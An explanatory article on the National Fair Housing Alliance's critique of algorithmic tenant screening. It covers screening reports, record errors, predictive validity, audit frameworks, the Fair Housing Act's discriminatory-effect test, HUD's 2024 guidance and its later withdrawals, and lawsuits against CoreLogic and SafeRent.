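# The National Fair Housing Alliance on Algorithmic Tenant Screening and Rental Housing

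## NFHA, tenant screening software and the laws that govern it

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) is a US civil rights organization that works against discrimination in housing and lending. Founded in 1988 and based in Washington, D.C., it is the trade association for local fair housing groups, mostly nonprofits that take complaints from people who think a landlord or lender turned them away unlawfully. Its president, Lisa Rice (2024), put its membership at over 170 organizations in *AI Innovation Explored*, her testimony to a US House committee. NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) says that local groups and the Department of Justice together handled 20,805 housing discrimination complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 the year before. More than 55 percent concerned disability.

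NFHA does not take the drop as a sign of less discrimination. Many of the local groups depend on federal grants, and NFHA says the administration's attempts to cut those grants closed some offices for a time and forced most groups to reduce their services. In August 2026 a federal judge blocked a grant overhaul that would have defunded more than 100 of the groups, according to NFHA's *Fair Housing Groups Nationwide Will Stay Open After Federal Court Ruling* (2026). The grants come from the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), whose policies NFHA criticizes. HUD also administers the main federal law against housing discrimination.

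### From credit scores to algorithms in general

The first automated systems NFHA challenged were the scores that lenders and insurers compute from a customer's financial history. It reached early settlements over such systems with Prudential, State Farm, Nationwide and Allstate. Rice told Congress that the problem lies in the data the formulas use. Credit scores do not include race, but mainstream banks are concentrated in mostly White neighborhoods, and payday lenders and check cashers in communities of color. These businesses often do not report good repayment to the credit bureaus, so a borrower can pay on time for years without those payments appearing in their credit history. Rice said that roughly a third of Black and Latino people have no credit score.

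If that argument holds for credit, it also holds wherever past exclusion has shaped the records a formula reads, and NFHA thinks court files on evictions and arrests are such records. Rice said NFHA began treating algorithms as a field of their own because of its lawsuit against Facebook over housing advertisements, which ended in a 2019 settlement. During the case, NFHA concluded that technology was "the new civil and human rights frontier" and set up a technical team.

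The team is now called the Responsible AI Lab and is led by Michael Akinwumi, a data scientist who is also NFHA's chief AI officer. NFHA's *Responsible AI Lab* page lists five lines of work: fair access to housing, privacy, explanations for automated decisions, reliability, and when a human process should take precedence over an automated one. NFHA's *AI Alignment* page adds the security of AI systems and whether people can correct them or shut them down.

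The Lab's publications, which NFHA's *Research* page lists from 2021 to June 2026, lean toward lending. In a 2024 study, for example, the Lab and the company FairPlay AI tested a new way of building mortgage models. In preliminary results, the method cut disparities for groups such as Black and Hispanic borrowers by up to 13 percent in loan approval and up to 20 percent in pricing, with no loss of accuracy. Tenant screening comes up in a 2023 privacy report that NFHA wrote with TechEquity Collaborative, but no entry on the page describes a test of a commercial tenant screening product. NFHA relies mainly on other people's research for its arguments about tenant screening.

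The Lab also has ties to industry. NFHA (2026) announced that the sponsors of the Lab's 2026 symposium included Google, Zillow, JPMorgan Chase, Nationwide and Facebook's owner, Meta. Nationwide and Meta had earlier settled with NFHA.

### One application, step by step

A tenant screening company gathers records about rental applicants and sells reports on them to housing providers, meaning landlords, property managers and anyone else who decides who may rent a home. In November 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, studied the industry, which has a few large firms and hundreds of small ones. The CFPB's *Tenant Background Checks Market Report* draws on public information about 17 companies, and its staff were somewhat unsure how representative these were. According to *Money*, the bureau found that most landlords, big and small, now use tenant background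 checks.

Estimates of the industry's size vary with what people count. HUD's guidance on tenant screening (2024) cites the CFPB's 2022 figure of about $1 billion a year. Rice told Congress the industry was worth "billions". *Background Check Services in the US*, a market research report, put 2023 revenue at $4.3 billion, but that includes checks on job applicants. Planetizen's *Tenant Screening* (2025) still has "a billion-dollar industry" in its headline, so the CFPB's figure remains the one to use for tenant screening alone.

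An imaginary applicant has a credit score of 680 and one old eviction case, which she won. She pays an application fee, probably not her first. Almost every renter has to pay for an application and background check, and usually for several, according to *Response to the FTC's Request for Information on Tenant Screening*, which the advocacy group Upturn sent to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency. The applicant then enters her name, date of birth, address and other identifying details.

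The screening company's software searches for records that match those details. It draws on credit reports, public court databases and datasets bought from court systems or data brokers. HUD noted that some purchased datasets are never updated after the sale, so a report can miss later court actions. Matches can also be imprecise, since a court record that gives a surname and an initial but no date of birth could belong to many people.

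Tenant screening reports tend to include eviction records regardless of how the case ended. The criminal records in them range from felonies to traffic tickets. Some companies add medical debt, student loans, and even the number of phone numbers an applicant has had.

Next the software applies criteria and standards to the file. HUD uses "criterion" for something the screening looks at, such as a credit score, and "standard" for the level that earns a positive recommendation, such as a score over 700. If a tool combines several criteria into one result, each criterion also has a weight. The housing provider, the screening company, or both may choose the criteria, standards and weights. Even when the housing provider chooses, the company decides which options to offer and whether any are preselected.

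The housing provider then receives a report, which may detail every record or show only "passed" or "failed" under a few headings. Many reports include a screening score, which here means any number, grade or accept-or-deny recommendation that software derives from the applicant's records. The housing provider accepts the applicant, refuses her, or accepts her with a condition such as an extra fee. Some housing providers also run these reports on existing tenants, for instance after a building changes owners, to decide whose leases to renew.

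Housing providers have ordinary reasons to want this service. Industry associations and screening companies told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, that reports help owners catch false names and fabricated pay stubs and avoid applicants who are likely to miss rent (*Rental Housing*, 2025). Some companies also advertise automated screening as less likely to discriminate. HUD accepted that choosing tenants who will pay the rent and keep to the lease is a legitimate aim.

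### Fixed rules and learned models

Suppose the housing provider in the example has set the software to pass applicants who have a credit score over 700 and no eviction record. The applicant fails both conditions, the second even though she won her case, because any eviction record disqualifies her. The rule is crude, but anyone can understand it. She can ask why the cutoff is 700 and why a case she won counts against her, and whoever chose those conditions can explain them.

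Other systems derive their criteria from data. In HUD's description, a developer gives a model information about people who have and haven't been through an eviction, and directs it to "learn" which variables correlate with eviction. Those variables become the criteria for future applicants. The woman with the 680 score might pass or fail under such a model, and her old court case might count heavily or hardly at all, depending on what happened to people with similar files. Her credit score could affect the result without anyone having decided that it should. Eviction is also only a rough measure of what a housing provider wants to know, because whether a tenant who fell behind ended up in court depended partly on the previous landlord's patience.

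It is hard to say how common machine learning is in tenant screening. GAO reported that some tools use it to predict an applicant's reliability, but did not say what share do. HUD observed that screening companies increasingly advertise machine learning while disclosing little about what it does. In some products it may only search court records and report, for example, three misdemeanors, leaving a person to decide whether that is too many.

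NFHA's definition of AI does not distinguish simple filters from models learned from data. Rice told Congress that NFHA counts as AI any computerized mechanism that finds patterns in data, analyzes data by logic or established rules, or generates patterns. That definition covers the credit scoring algorithm that Fair, Isaac and Company built in the late 1950s, as well as a two-line rule about eviction records. A broad definition makes sense because simple rules can also exclude people unfairly. But when NFHA complains about "algorithmic" screening, it may mean a simple filter, and the objection that nobody can explain the result applies far better to a learned model.

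### The Fair Housing Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act

Two federal statutes, both much older than the current software, govern most disputes over screening reports. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibits discrimination in the sale, rental and financing of homes because of race, color, religion, sex, national origin, disability or familial status (which mostly means having children under eighteen). HUD and the Department of Justice enforce it. A person who believes a housing provider has broken the law can complain to HUD for free or sue.

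The Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates tenant screening reports as well as conventional credit reports. According to GAO's summary, a company needs a permissible purpose to obtain a report, the business that compiles it must follow "reasonable procedures to assure the maximum possible accuracy" of its contents, and anyone who rejects an applicant because of a report must disclose that. The compiler must also investigate when an applicant disputes a record. The FTC and the CFPB share enforcement.

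If the applicant's old eviction case belongs to a stranger with the same name, she can dispute the record under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If the case is hers and the report describes it correctly, the Act entitles her to notice that the report counted against her but gives her no right to contest the record's relevance. In 2024, HUD recommended that screening companies let applicants contest accurate records too, such as an eviction that grew out of domestic violence. HUD presented this as a way to promote compliance with the Fair Housing Act and acknowledged that it went beyond what the credit reporting law requires.

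The Fair Housing Act applies to a housing provider's policy of rejecting everyone with an accurate eviction record only when the policy has some connection to a protected characteristic. Poverty is not a protected characteristic, and neither is paying with a Housing Choice Voucher, a federal subsidy that covers part of a low-income tenant's rent to a private landlord. NFHA has therefore had to frame a federal complaint about voucher holders as a complaint about race.

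Neither statute requires a company to prove that its product works before selling it. GAO found that federal agencies generally have no direct role in monitoring these tools. Agencies enforce the statutes case by case, usually after someone has been denied an apartment.

### Intent, effect and proxy

Intentional discrimination means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. The most obvious form is a screening criterion that uses the characteristic itself, but HUD also gave less obvious examples. A housing provider discriminates intentionally by adopting a very broad ban on criminal records to keep "too many" Black people out of a building, even if the ban lets in some Black applicants and excludes some White ones. A provider also discriminates intentionally by waiving a requirement for White applicants but not for similar Black applicants.

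A rule that is neutral on its face has a discriminatory effect, also called disparate impact, when it disproportionately harms a protected group or creates or reinforces segregation, even if nobody intended to discriminate. A ban on applicants with any eviction record would have such an effect in a city where Black tenants face eviction cases far more often than White tenants do. Such a rule can be lawful, but HUD's position in 2024 was that it breaks the law if it is not necessary to a substantial, legitimate interest, or if a less discriminatory practice would serve that interest.

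A proxy is a variable so closely correlated with a protected characteristic that it can stand in for it. HUD's example was the ZIP code, which is closely tied to race in much of the United States. HUD classed the use of a proxy as a screening criterion under intentional discrimination, which fits a housing provider who picks ZIP codes by hand better than it fits a learned model. HUD warned that many factors can jointly act as a proxy even if none would alone, and that when race is removed from a model's inputs, the model may put more weight on the remaining ones and produce the old result again. This can happen without anyone intending or even noticing it. A law that covered only intentional discrimination would be hard to apply to such a model, which is much of the reason NFHA defends the discriminatory-effect standard so strongly.

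### Dates, 2023 to 2026

The dates up to May 2024 are those in Rice's testimony.

- May 30, 2023: NFHA filed a comment with the FTC and the CFPB, which had asked the public for information on tenant screening.
- July 20, 2023: a federal court in Connecticut held that the screening company CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions was not liable for discrimination.
- July 26, 2023: a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss a discrimination suit against another screening company, SafeRent Solutions.
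- April 29, 2024: HUD issued its guidance on tenant screening, together with guidance on digital housing advertisements.
- May 2024: NFHA and other fair housing groups brought a complaint against the rental software company Tenant Turner.
- December 2024: the court approved a settlement in the SafeRent case, according to GAO.
- February 2025: GAO noticed that HUD had taken the tenant screening guidance off its website.
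- September 17, 2025: HUD's withdrawal of the advertising guidance took effect, though HUD published the list of withdrawn documents only in April 2026, in its *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026).
- January 14, 2026: HUD proposed to remove all its regulations on discriminatory effect, a step that the landlords' association set out for its members in the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).
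- July 17, 2026: HUD announced the withdrawal of 13 more documents, which Williams (2026), in *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents*, listed by title. The tenant screening guidance is on neither the April list nor the July one.
- September 17, 2026: fourteen state attorneys general affirmed that they would go on enforcing civil rights protections. NFHA welcomed this in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026), and described the federal administration as still moving to eliminate the discriminatory-effect standard.

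## NFHA's 2023 case against screening scores: accuracy, prediction and explanation

On February 28, 2023, the FTC and the CFPB asked the public how background checks affect people looking for a rental home. The request was ten pages long and contained nearly 100 questions, according to Saul Ewing's *FTC and CFPB Investigating Background Screening Issues Affecting Rental Housing Tenants*. It asked how housing providers use criminal and eviction records, how errors affect their decisions, how they set application fees, what they tell applicants about the criteria, and what role algorithms play. The FTC allowed 90 days for replies and said they would help inform enforcement and policy. PolicyLink, an advocacy group that replied, counted over 500 responses.

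NFHA filed its comment on May 30, 2023. This account relies on the July 2024 testimony of Rice, who summarized the comment in one paragraph without naming the research behind it. According to Rice, NFHA argued that screening for criminal, credit and eviction history disproportionately harms people of color, immigrants, voucher holders and renters with disabilities. NFHA found this especially troubling because it saw no evidence that such records predict whether someone will pay the rent. It also warned that housing providers increasingly rely on algorithms, which may perpetuate the bias and make refusals harder to understand.

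Rice also worried that developers may build a model on faulty data without the applicant or the housing provider knowing. Rice said companies disclose little about a model's inputs, design, testing or predictive power, so the applicant has no way to challenge the result. Rice had "significant concerns" about how well anyone manages these systems' risks.

These complaints are distinct, though easy to confuse. The imaginary applicant's old eviction case may really be hers and still be no help in predicting whether she will pay. Eviction records may also predict missed rent quite well on average, even if the one in her file belongs to a stranger. In either case, she may never find out why her application was rejected. The evidence is much stronger for some of these complaints than for others.

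### Who the records count against

The claim of unequal harm by race has solid support. *Digital Denials* (Wu, Nelson and Kuehnhoff, 2023), a National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) report, cites an American Civil Liberties Union study in which Black tenants faced eviction filings twice as often as White tenants did. Landlords who reject anyone with an eviction record carry that gap into tenants' later applications. Credit scores, as Rice told Congress, miss much of the good repayment history of Black and Latino borrowers.

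The evidence on voucher holders is thinner but suggestive. TechEquity (2023) described a woman with a voucher, three children, a job, a credit score of 629 and no criminal or adverse rental history. Six apartment complexes turned her down, and she paid a nonrefundable fee each time. The last refusal letter cited a screening report. One case can't show how often this happens, but 65 percent of the advocates who answered an NCLC survey had seen private housing providers reject voucher holders over credit scores. Since the voucher covers part of the rent, an old credit card debt ought to matter less for these tenants than for others. Rice's testimony gives no figures for immigrants or renters with disabilities, so the claim is harder to judge for those groups.

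The Consumer Data Industry Association, the trade group for credit bureaus and screening companies, replied in its *Comment to Tenant Screening Request for Information* (2023) by addressing what housing providers would do without the records. It cited a survey of 157 providers in cheaper parts of Baltimore, Cleveland, Dallas and Washington. Smaller providers more often relied on gut feeling, judging applicants on appearance, demeanor, family status and even race. The association also cited a field experiment on hiring. When job applications asked about criminal records, White applicants got 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants. After new laws made employers drop the question, the gap grew to 43 percent.

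This is a good argument against simply hiding records from housing providers, but a weaker one for any particular use of them. A provider could stop counting eviction cases that the tenant won and still apply one written standard to everybody. The argument does undercut the CFPB's 2022 complaint that a single algorithmic score was replacing the "more nuanced and holistic evaluation" that smaller landlords used to make, because some of those landlords were inspecting children for cleanliness.

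### Errors in the records

The CFPB analyzed more than 24,000 complaints about tenant background checks, of which over 16,000 concerned incorrect information and another 4,500 concerned trouble getting companies to fix it. In focus groups with 44 renters, participants said they had lost homes over records that were out of date or belonged to someone else. Those who tried to correct their reports couldn't, and the same errors appeared on later ones.

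None of this evidence gives an error rate, because the CFPB's *Consumer Snapshot* drew on complaints and commissioned interviews, and nobody knows how many accurate reports companies sold for each bad one. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Purported Problems With Tenant Background Checks* (2022) counts about 26,700 complaints between January 2019 and September 2022, or around 600 a month in a country with over 100 million renters. But many renters never see their reports, so they can't complain about them.

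In April 2023, NCLC surveyed 253 lawyers, housing counselors and other advocates who help renters, in 35 states and Washington, D.C. It asked which problems with records they had seen create a barrier to renting.

| Problem | Eviction records | Criminal records |
|---|---|---|
| Record on the wrong person's report | 47% | 43% |
| Sealed or expunged record | 31% | 41% |
| Record older than seven years | 53% | 50% |
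| Wrongly described or classified | 62% | 26% |
| Tenant won, or charge dropped or overturned | 81% | 54% |

The table shows the share of advocates who had seen each problem, not the share of reports that contained it. Nearly half the respondents had seen an eviction record on the wrong person's report at least once, but such mistakes could still be either common or fairly rare. Advocates also mostly meet renters who are already in trouble, and between 82 and 124 respondents skipped any given question. NCLC had a stake as well, as co-counsel in a lawsuit against the screening company SafeRent. The last row isn't strictly about errors, because a report that lists a case the tenant won may be accurate. The complaint is that a housing provider held the case against her.

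The industry association called its data reliable and pointed to the accuracy standards and dispute rights in the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The right to dispute helps renters less than borrowers, because the apartment may be rented to someone else before the company finishes investigating. In NCLC's survey, 86 percent of respondents had seen housing providers ignore a dispute and reject the applicant.

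Errors recur and are hard to fix in time. How often they happen is unknown, and Wu and colleagues themselves urged the agencies to study it. There is even less evidence for Rice's worry about faulty data in the *development* of models. Thousands of misattributed evictions in a training set could distort the weights for everyone, but the complaints and the survey concern only errors in individual files, which hurt the applicant concerned.

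### Do the records predict missed rent?

The industry association said that credit and eviction information helps show whether people will be able and willing to pay, and whether they will look after the property. NFHA said there was no evidence that it helps show whether they will be able and willing to pay. Rice made a narrower claim to Congress that is easier to defend, saying that the CFPB had found no independent verification of screening reports' predictive power.

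Credit history probably has some connection with missed rent, since running out of money causes both unpaid loans and unpaid rent. Its value for screening depends on how strong that connection is, and whether it still helps once the housing provider knows the applicant's income and whether a voucher covers part of the rent. Wu and colleagues pointed out that developers designed credit scores to predict late loan payments. Past rent payments are the most obvious evidence about rent, but consumer reporting files include them for only 1.7 to 2.3 percent of US renters, according to industry estimates that the CFPB reported. Rice cited research showing that past rent payments are highly predictive of mortgage payments, which is a reason to add rent history to the files but doesn't show how well a credit card record predicts rent.

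Some companies may know more than they publish. TransUnion, a credit bureau, says its tenant score reflects an analysis of more than 500,000 resident records, and the software company RealPage advertises a "massive, proprietary database of outcomes". Outsiders can't check either claim. Federal rules require credit scores for lending to be "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", and bank regulators have reviewed the models. No such requirement applies to tenant scores. The CFPB observed that documented model validation, which is routine in lending, did not appear to be common in tenant risk modeling. Of Rice's three concerns, this most directly supports the one about weak risk management.

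According to the industry's own comment, screening companies often don't learn whether the housing provider accepted the applicant. Without that information, they can hardly know whether the applicant went on to pay rent.

Even good records of tenants' payments would leave out the applicants who were turned away. A housing provider that accepts only people with credit scores over 700 never finds out how an applicant with 680 would have done. A fair test would need housing providers with different cutoffs, or one that dropped its cutoff for a while, and would compare the rent that similar tenants paid. It should not use eviction filings as the measure of failure, because where landlords sue Black tenants more readily, a model that predicts filings would look accurate partly by predicting who gets sued.

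Nobody in this dispute has produced such a test, so the value of the records is unproven. In its wording, NFHA sometimes conflates this with proof that the records have no value.

NFHA's premise also leaves out one of the main reasons housing providers check criminal records, which is to judge danger to other residents and staff. A lack of evidence about rent payment doesn't really address that aim. CDT (2023), a digital rights group, considered both aims in its own comment and argued that credit, criminal and eviction records are all unreliable as screening criteria. Wu and colleagues wrote that research has not established that criminal records predict success as a tenant. NFHA's argument about prediction doesn't apply to the fraud checks that industry associations described to GAO, because spotting a fabricated pay stub doesn't require a forecast.

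### Reasons for refusal

Applicants refused a home because of a screening report have a legal right to be told so, but they may not be. In NCLC's survey of advocates, 34 percent said private housing providers send the required notice only sometimes, 34 percent said rarely, and 14 percent said never. Respondents reported better compliance among subsidized housing providers. The survey also found that 63 percent of respondents thought private providers rarely or never disclose their criteria in enough detail for someone to decide whether to apply. According to the National Housing Law Project's *CFPB FTC tenant screening comments*, this lack of information leads people to apply for homes they were never going to get, leaves factual errors unnoticed, and obscures the reasoning behind refusals.

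A score can hide information that a full report would show. If the software counts an arrest as a conviction, or treats a ten-year-old offense as five years old, its recommendation may be wrong even though the underlying record is accurate. Someone has to compare the two to notice the error, yet 46 percent of respondents said that private housing providers rarely or never look at the data behind a score. Housing providers' staff told a legal services lawyer in Texas that their software showed only a green "go" or a red "stop".

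The industry association described the same arrangement differently. It said that housing providers always have access to the full report and regularly override the first recommendation. They keep the details from front-line staff, it said, to protect applicants' privacy and keep decisions consistent. The two descriptions could both be true if head office can see the full file while leasing staff see only a colored light. Practice also varies by place. A lawyer in Minnesota said that most housing providers there didn't request scores, and that even when they had scores, most relied on the underlying data.

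The association agreed with NFHA that applicants would benefit from notices that give the reasons for a refusal, as lenders' notices must, and said some companies' software can already write them. This complicates NFHA's claim that algorithms make refusals harder to understand. Software that applies fixed rules can print the reason for a refusal automatically, while a landlord acting on a bad feeling about an applicant won't give one. Apart from learned models, the claim fits best where a system shows the leasing office only a color.

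### A screening score under NFHA's audit framework

NFHA had already proposed an audit for algorithms in housing and lending, including tenant screening, in *Purpose, Process, and Monitoring* (Akinwumi, Rice and Sharma, 2022). Much of the audit was borrowed from the guidance that federal regulators gave banks in 2011 on managing the risks of their models. An auditor could, for example, apply it to a learned score that recommends refusing anyone below a cutoff.

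In the Purpose stage, before examining the model's code, the auditor asks what problem the score is meant to solve, whose interests it serves, and what the algorithm optimizes. If the housing provider cares about missed rent but the developer trained the model on eviction filings, the auditor should find the mismatch at this stage. The auditor also asks what the cutoff and pass rate are and how they affect different groups. Akinwumi and colleagues acknowledge that an audit may conclude that some systems shouldn't exist.

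In the Process stage, the auditor examines how the developer built the score, including the data used and whether the people who built it were trained in fair housing law. One report shows how each variable is distributed across outcomes and protected groups, and another shows where values are missing. The second would matter for the woman who won her eviction case, since 76 percent of NCLC's respondents had seen eviction records with a missing or incorrect outcome. The auditor then reviews tests for proxies, asks whether the developer looked for a less discriminatory model, and compares the model's accuracy and fairness on its training data and on data held back for testing. Finally, the auditor samples applicants from the top and bottom tenths of the scores, with every racial group represented, and reads the explanations for their results. The developer must also write down the model's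 known limits, such as a type of building it was never meant for.

Monitoring starts once housing providers are using the score. The auditor checks whether current applicants still resemble the people in the training data. One suggested measure is the population stability index, which sorts scores into bands. For each band, it multiplies the change in the share of applicants by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, then adds up the results. If the share of applicants with low scores rises from 20 to 30 percent, and everyone else falls from 80 to 70, the index is about 0.05. Analysts commonly treat anything under 0.1 as stable, so they would not flag this 50 percent increase in the share of low scores. The index also doesn't show whose scores fell, so the framework compares fairness measures before and after release as well. The auditor uses all these results to decide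 whether to retrain, patch or retire the model.

The framework covers most of the right questions about a score, but it sets no threshold for when a disparity is too large. It also depends on the company's cooperation, and it calls for comparisons between protected groups only where the data exist, so a screening company that never records race could leave many of those comparisons undone. The audit is better at finding faults in a model than in one person's file. If a stranger's eviction record ends up in an applicant's file, the data look complete, and only the applicant is likely to notice the error.

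### After the comments

The Justice Department, the FTC, the CFPB and HUD later published a joint guide to renters' rights in background checks, according to Rental Housing Journal's *Tenant Background Checks and Your Rights*. The guide covered rights renters already had under federal law. NCLC had asked for much more, including FTC rules on how housing providers use screening and CFPB rules on inaccurate reports.

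Federal policy has since moved the other way. In a comment of August 14, 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) listed the agencies' withdrawals. In May 2025 the CFPB dropped its guidance on how lenders that use complex algorithms should explain refusals. In August 2026 the FTC announced that it would no longer pursue discrimination under Section 5 of the FTC Act, the section NCLC had wanted it to use for rules on tenant screening.

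NFHA addressed that comment to Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, who had asked about AI in finance and housing. It wants Congress to require specific, accurate and actionable reasons for decisions by AI systems that credit law doesn't cover. The passage refers to systems in "financial services and housing", which includes refusals to rent, though it never mentions tenant screening. NFHA defines AI so broadly that a two-line rule about eviction records would also count. NFHA also asked for independent audits before and after release, recommended its own framework for them, and proposed that companies publish the variables their systems consider or at least keep a list for regulators. It offered no new evidence on whether rental records are predictive.

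The list of variables is the easiest of these ideas to carry out, and Louisiana has tried something similar. Housing providers there that charge an application fee must state whether they consider credit scores, employment, criminal history or eviction records. A legal services lawyer in the state told NCLC that this often isn't enough for people to decide whether to apply. The woman with the old eviction case would learn that eviction records count, but not that a case she won counts as much as one she lost. She would learn that if the landlord had to give specific reasons for a denial, but only after she had paid the fee and been turned down.

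## Discriminatory effect and who is responsible for it

With specific reasons, the woman with the 680 credit score would know why the landlord refused her, but she still wouldn't get the apartment. To challenge the 700 cutoff, she has to argue that it is unlawful. If nobody chose it to keep out a protected group, her main claim under the Fair Housing Act is discriminatory effect.

### The three-step test

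HUD's 2013 regulations set out a test for claims of discriminatory effect, based partly on earlier court decisions, according to HUD's (2026) proposal to repeal them. The complainant must first prove that a policy causes, or predictably will cause, disproportionate harm to a protected group, or that it reinforces segregation. National, state or local statistics can serve as evidence. If she succeeds, the housing provider must prove that the policy is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest that is not speculative. If the provider does so, the complainant can still win by proving that another practice would serve the same interest with a smaller discriminatory effect.

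The figures in this example are invented. A landlord who wants tenants to pay on time receives 100 applications from each of two racial groups, A and B. The table compares his credit cutoff with a rule that accepts anyone who hasn't missed rent in the past two years.

| Rule | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | B's rate as a share of A's | Accepted tenants who later miss rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
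| Credit score over 700 | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 50% | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| No missed rent in two years | 65 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 85% | 12 of 120 (10%) |

An applicant from group B would start with the gap between 60 and 30. The test sets no ratio at which a gap becomes unlawful, so a court would have to judge whether this one is large enough. The landlord would then need evidence that the cutoff helps him avoid missed rent. The 10 percent figure doesn't prove that on its own, since it leaves out the 110 people he rejected. Even if he found better evidence, the applicant should win on these numbers, because she could point to the second row, where the gap is much smaller and the same share of tenants miss rent.

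If 24 of the 120 tenants accepted under the second rule, or 20 percent, had missed rent, the landlord could argue that the rule serves his interest poorly. HUD's test is whether another practice could serve that interest. It doesn't specify how much worse the other practice may perform, which can affect the outcome of a case. The landlord could also object that few screening files include rent payments, so he would have to collect bank statements or call previous landlords.

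HUD cited research finding that more than half of White households had credit scores above 700, compared with 21 percent of Black households, a wider gap than in the hypothetical example.

### Searching for a fairer model

An alternative to a landlord's fixed cutoff is easy to name, but if the score comes from a learned model, the alternative may be another model, and a developer could build any number of those. Many of them may be about equally accurate and still treat groups quite differently, which researchers call model multiplicity.

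*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), a paper from NFHA's Responsible AI Lab, offers a way to search for fairer models when a company has limited time, money or freedom to experiment. Developers often do this by adjusting the settings of a single type of model. The Lab tested what it calls a horizontal search, which compares different types. A developer might train a logistic regression and a random forest on the same records, then compare their accuracy and their results for each group. The paper treats the final choice as a judgment about trade-offs in a particular context, since no single fairness measure can determine it.

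A small company has the resources to do this. It can show that a fairer model exists, but a developer who tries four model families without finding one hasn't proved that none exists. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) gives a method for estimating an upper limit on how much more searching could help, so that a company has a principled reason to stop.

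In the same study, for almost every combination of model and dataset, the best and worst models differed in accuracy by less than 5 percent, while their disparate impact varied much more. Picking the fairest model would therefore usually have sacrificed little accuracy. The biggest exception was a set of random forests trained on federal mortgage records, where the fairest model might be about 5 percent less accurate. According to the study, companies have more data and better variables, so their results may differ.

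That warning matters even more for tenant screening, where companies withhold most of the outcome data. The National Fair Housing Alliance mentions no test on rental applications in its summary of the Lab's paper. A fairer tenant score could plausibly be nearly as accurate, but the evidence for this comes from outside tenant screening. The third step of the discriminatory-effect test requires the applicant to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, but the applicant has neither the model nor the records to train another. A search like the Lab's is therefore most useful if screening companies run it themselves, or if a court makes them hand over what an outside expert would need to run it.

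### HUD's advice to landlords and screening companies

HUD explained how the test applies to screening in guidance dated April 29, 2024. HUD (2024) announced it on May 2, together with separate guidance on housing advertisements, in response to an executive order from President Biden. The screening guidance covered every level of automation, from a person reading court files to machine learning.

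Much of HUD's guidance concerned relevance. HUD wrote that an eviction case is irrelevant if the tenant won, and that a housing provider should disregard a case if the record doesn't show who won. The woman's old case would then drop out of her file. On credit, HUD said it knew of no studies showing that credit scores accurately predict a successful tenancy. It suggested programming the software to skip the credit check for applicants with vouchers. A footnote exempted any future score designed for tenancy and proven predictive, so HUD was objecting to the use of lending scores rather than to all scoring.

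HUD also treated accuracy as a civil rights matter, because software that matches records by name alone makes more mistakes with surnames common among Hispanic, Asian and Black people. Across thousands of files, these mistakes can have a discriminatory effect, even if each one looks random. HUD therefore told companies to match several identifying details.

HUD thought a refusal letter should state the score the landlord required, the applicant's score and where it came from. It should also list every criterion she failed, attach the records and explain how to appeal. She could then correct an error, argue that an accurate record was irrelevant to her case, or show that her circumstances had changed. The screening company should include any correction in later reports. HUD wanted all this to happen quickly, so that a landlord wouldn't have to choose between leaving a unit empty and wrongly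 refusing someone.

For complex models, HUD recommended representative training data, regular checks that the model still predicts what it should, and similar error rates across groups. It preferred models that people can interpret, at least where they are nearly as accurate as the alternatives. The reason was legal as well as technical, because a company that can't explain its model may be unable to prove at the second step that the criteria behind a refusal were necessary.

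Most of this was recommended practice, not strictly required by law. NFHA's response, in Rice's testimony that July, was short and mostly descriptive. Rice picked out HUD's advice on what information a model should consider, on correcting errors and on giving clear reasons, all of which addressed complaints NFHA had made in 2023. She left out what HUD had said about liability, but went straight on to discuss two lawsuits whose outcomes depend on that issue.

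### Landlord or screening company

HUD maintained that landlords remain responsible for screening decisions when they use a screening company. If the company acts as the landlord's agent, the landlord is liable for its discrimination even without knowing about it. HUD therefore told landlords to check whether any recommendation to reject an applicant was consistent with their own policies.

It argued that the screening company can be liable too, because the Fair Housing Act prohibits certain acts regardless of who commits them. A company that plays a substantial role in a refusal may have broken the law even if the landlord makes the formal decision. HUD said that a score or recommendation can be enough, particularly if the company helped choose the criteria or their weights, and that a disclaimer in the contract generally won't protect the company.

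*Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* tested this argument. A mother wanted her disabled son to move into her apartment so that she could care for him, but CoreLogic's CrimSAFE software flagged an arrest from before he became disabled. The charge had been dismissed, and he had no conviction. In 2019 the court accepted that a screening company could be liable under the Act. In July 2023, after a trial, it held that the plaintiffs hadn't proved that CoreLogic made the housing unavailable in this instance. An appeal was still pending when HUD wrote its guidance.

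Six days after the trial ruling, the Massachusetts court in *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions* let a discrimination claim go ahead against SafeRent, which sold tenant screening scores. The Justice Department had filed a statement arguing that the Act covers such systems. Rice told Congress that the score relied partly on criminal records and was "ultimately unexplainable". HUD cited the ruling when discussing the risks of relying on credit history. SafeRent later settled, before any court had decided whether its scores were discriminatory. It agreed to pay about $2.3 million and accepted limits on the scores it provides for applicants with vouchers.

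The two cases are compatible. Courts have accepted that a screening company can be liable, but a plaintiff still has to connect the company's conduct to the refusal. That connection should be easier to show when the company chose the criteria and weights behind a score than when the landlord set a filter.

HUD urged screening companies to let landlords customize the criteria, and to offer either no default settings or the least exclusionary ones. This gives landlords more control but also shifts responsibility toward them, and a landlord with six apartments is unlikely to know which lookback period for criminal records has a discriminatory effect. HUD partly addressed this problem by telling companies not to offer options likely to cause trouble, such as unlimited lookback periods.

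### Whether the guidance still stands

HUD withdrew the advertising guidance. *Notice of the Withdrawal of FHEO Guidance Documents* (Gibbs, September 2025) lists it among documents that HUD staff and the public should no longer rely on.

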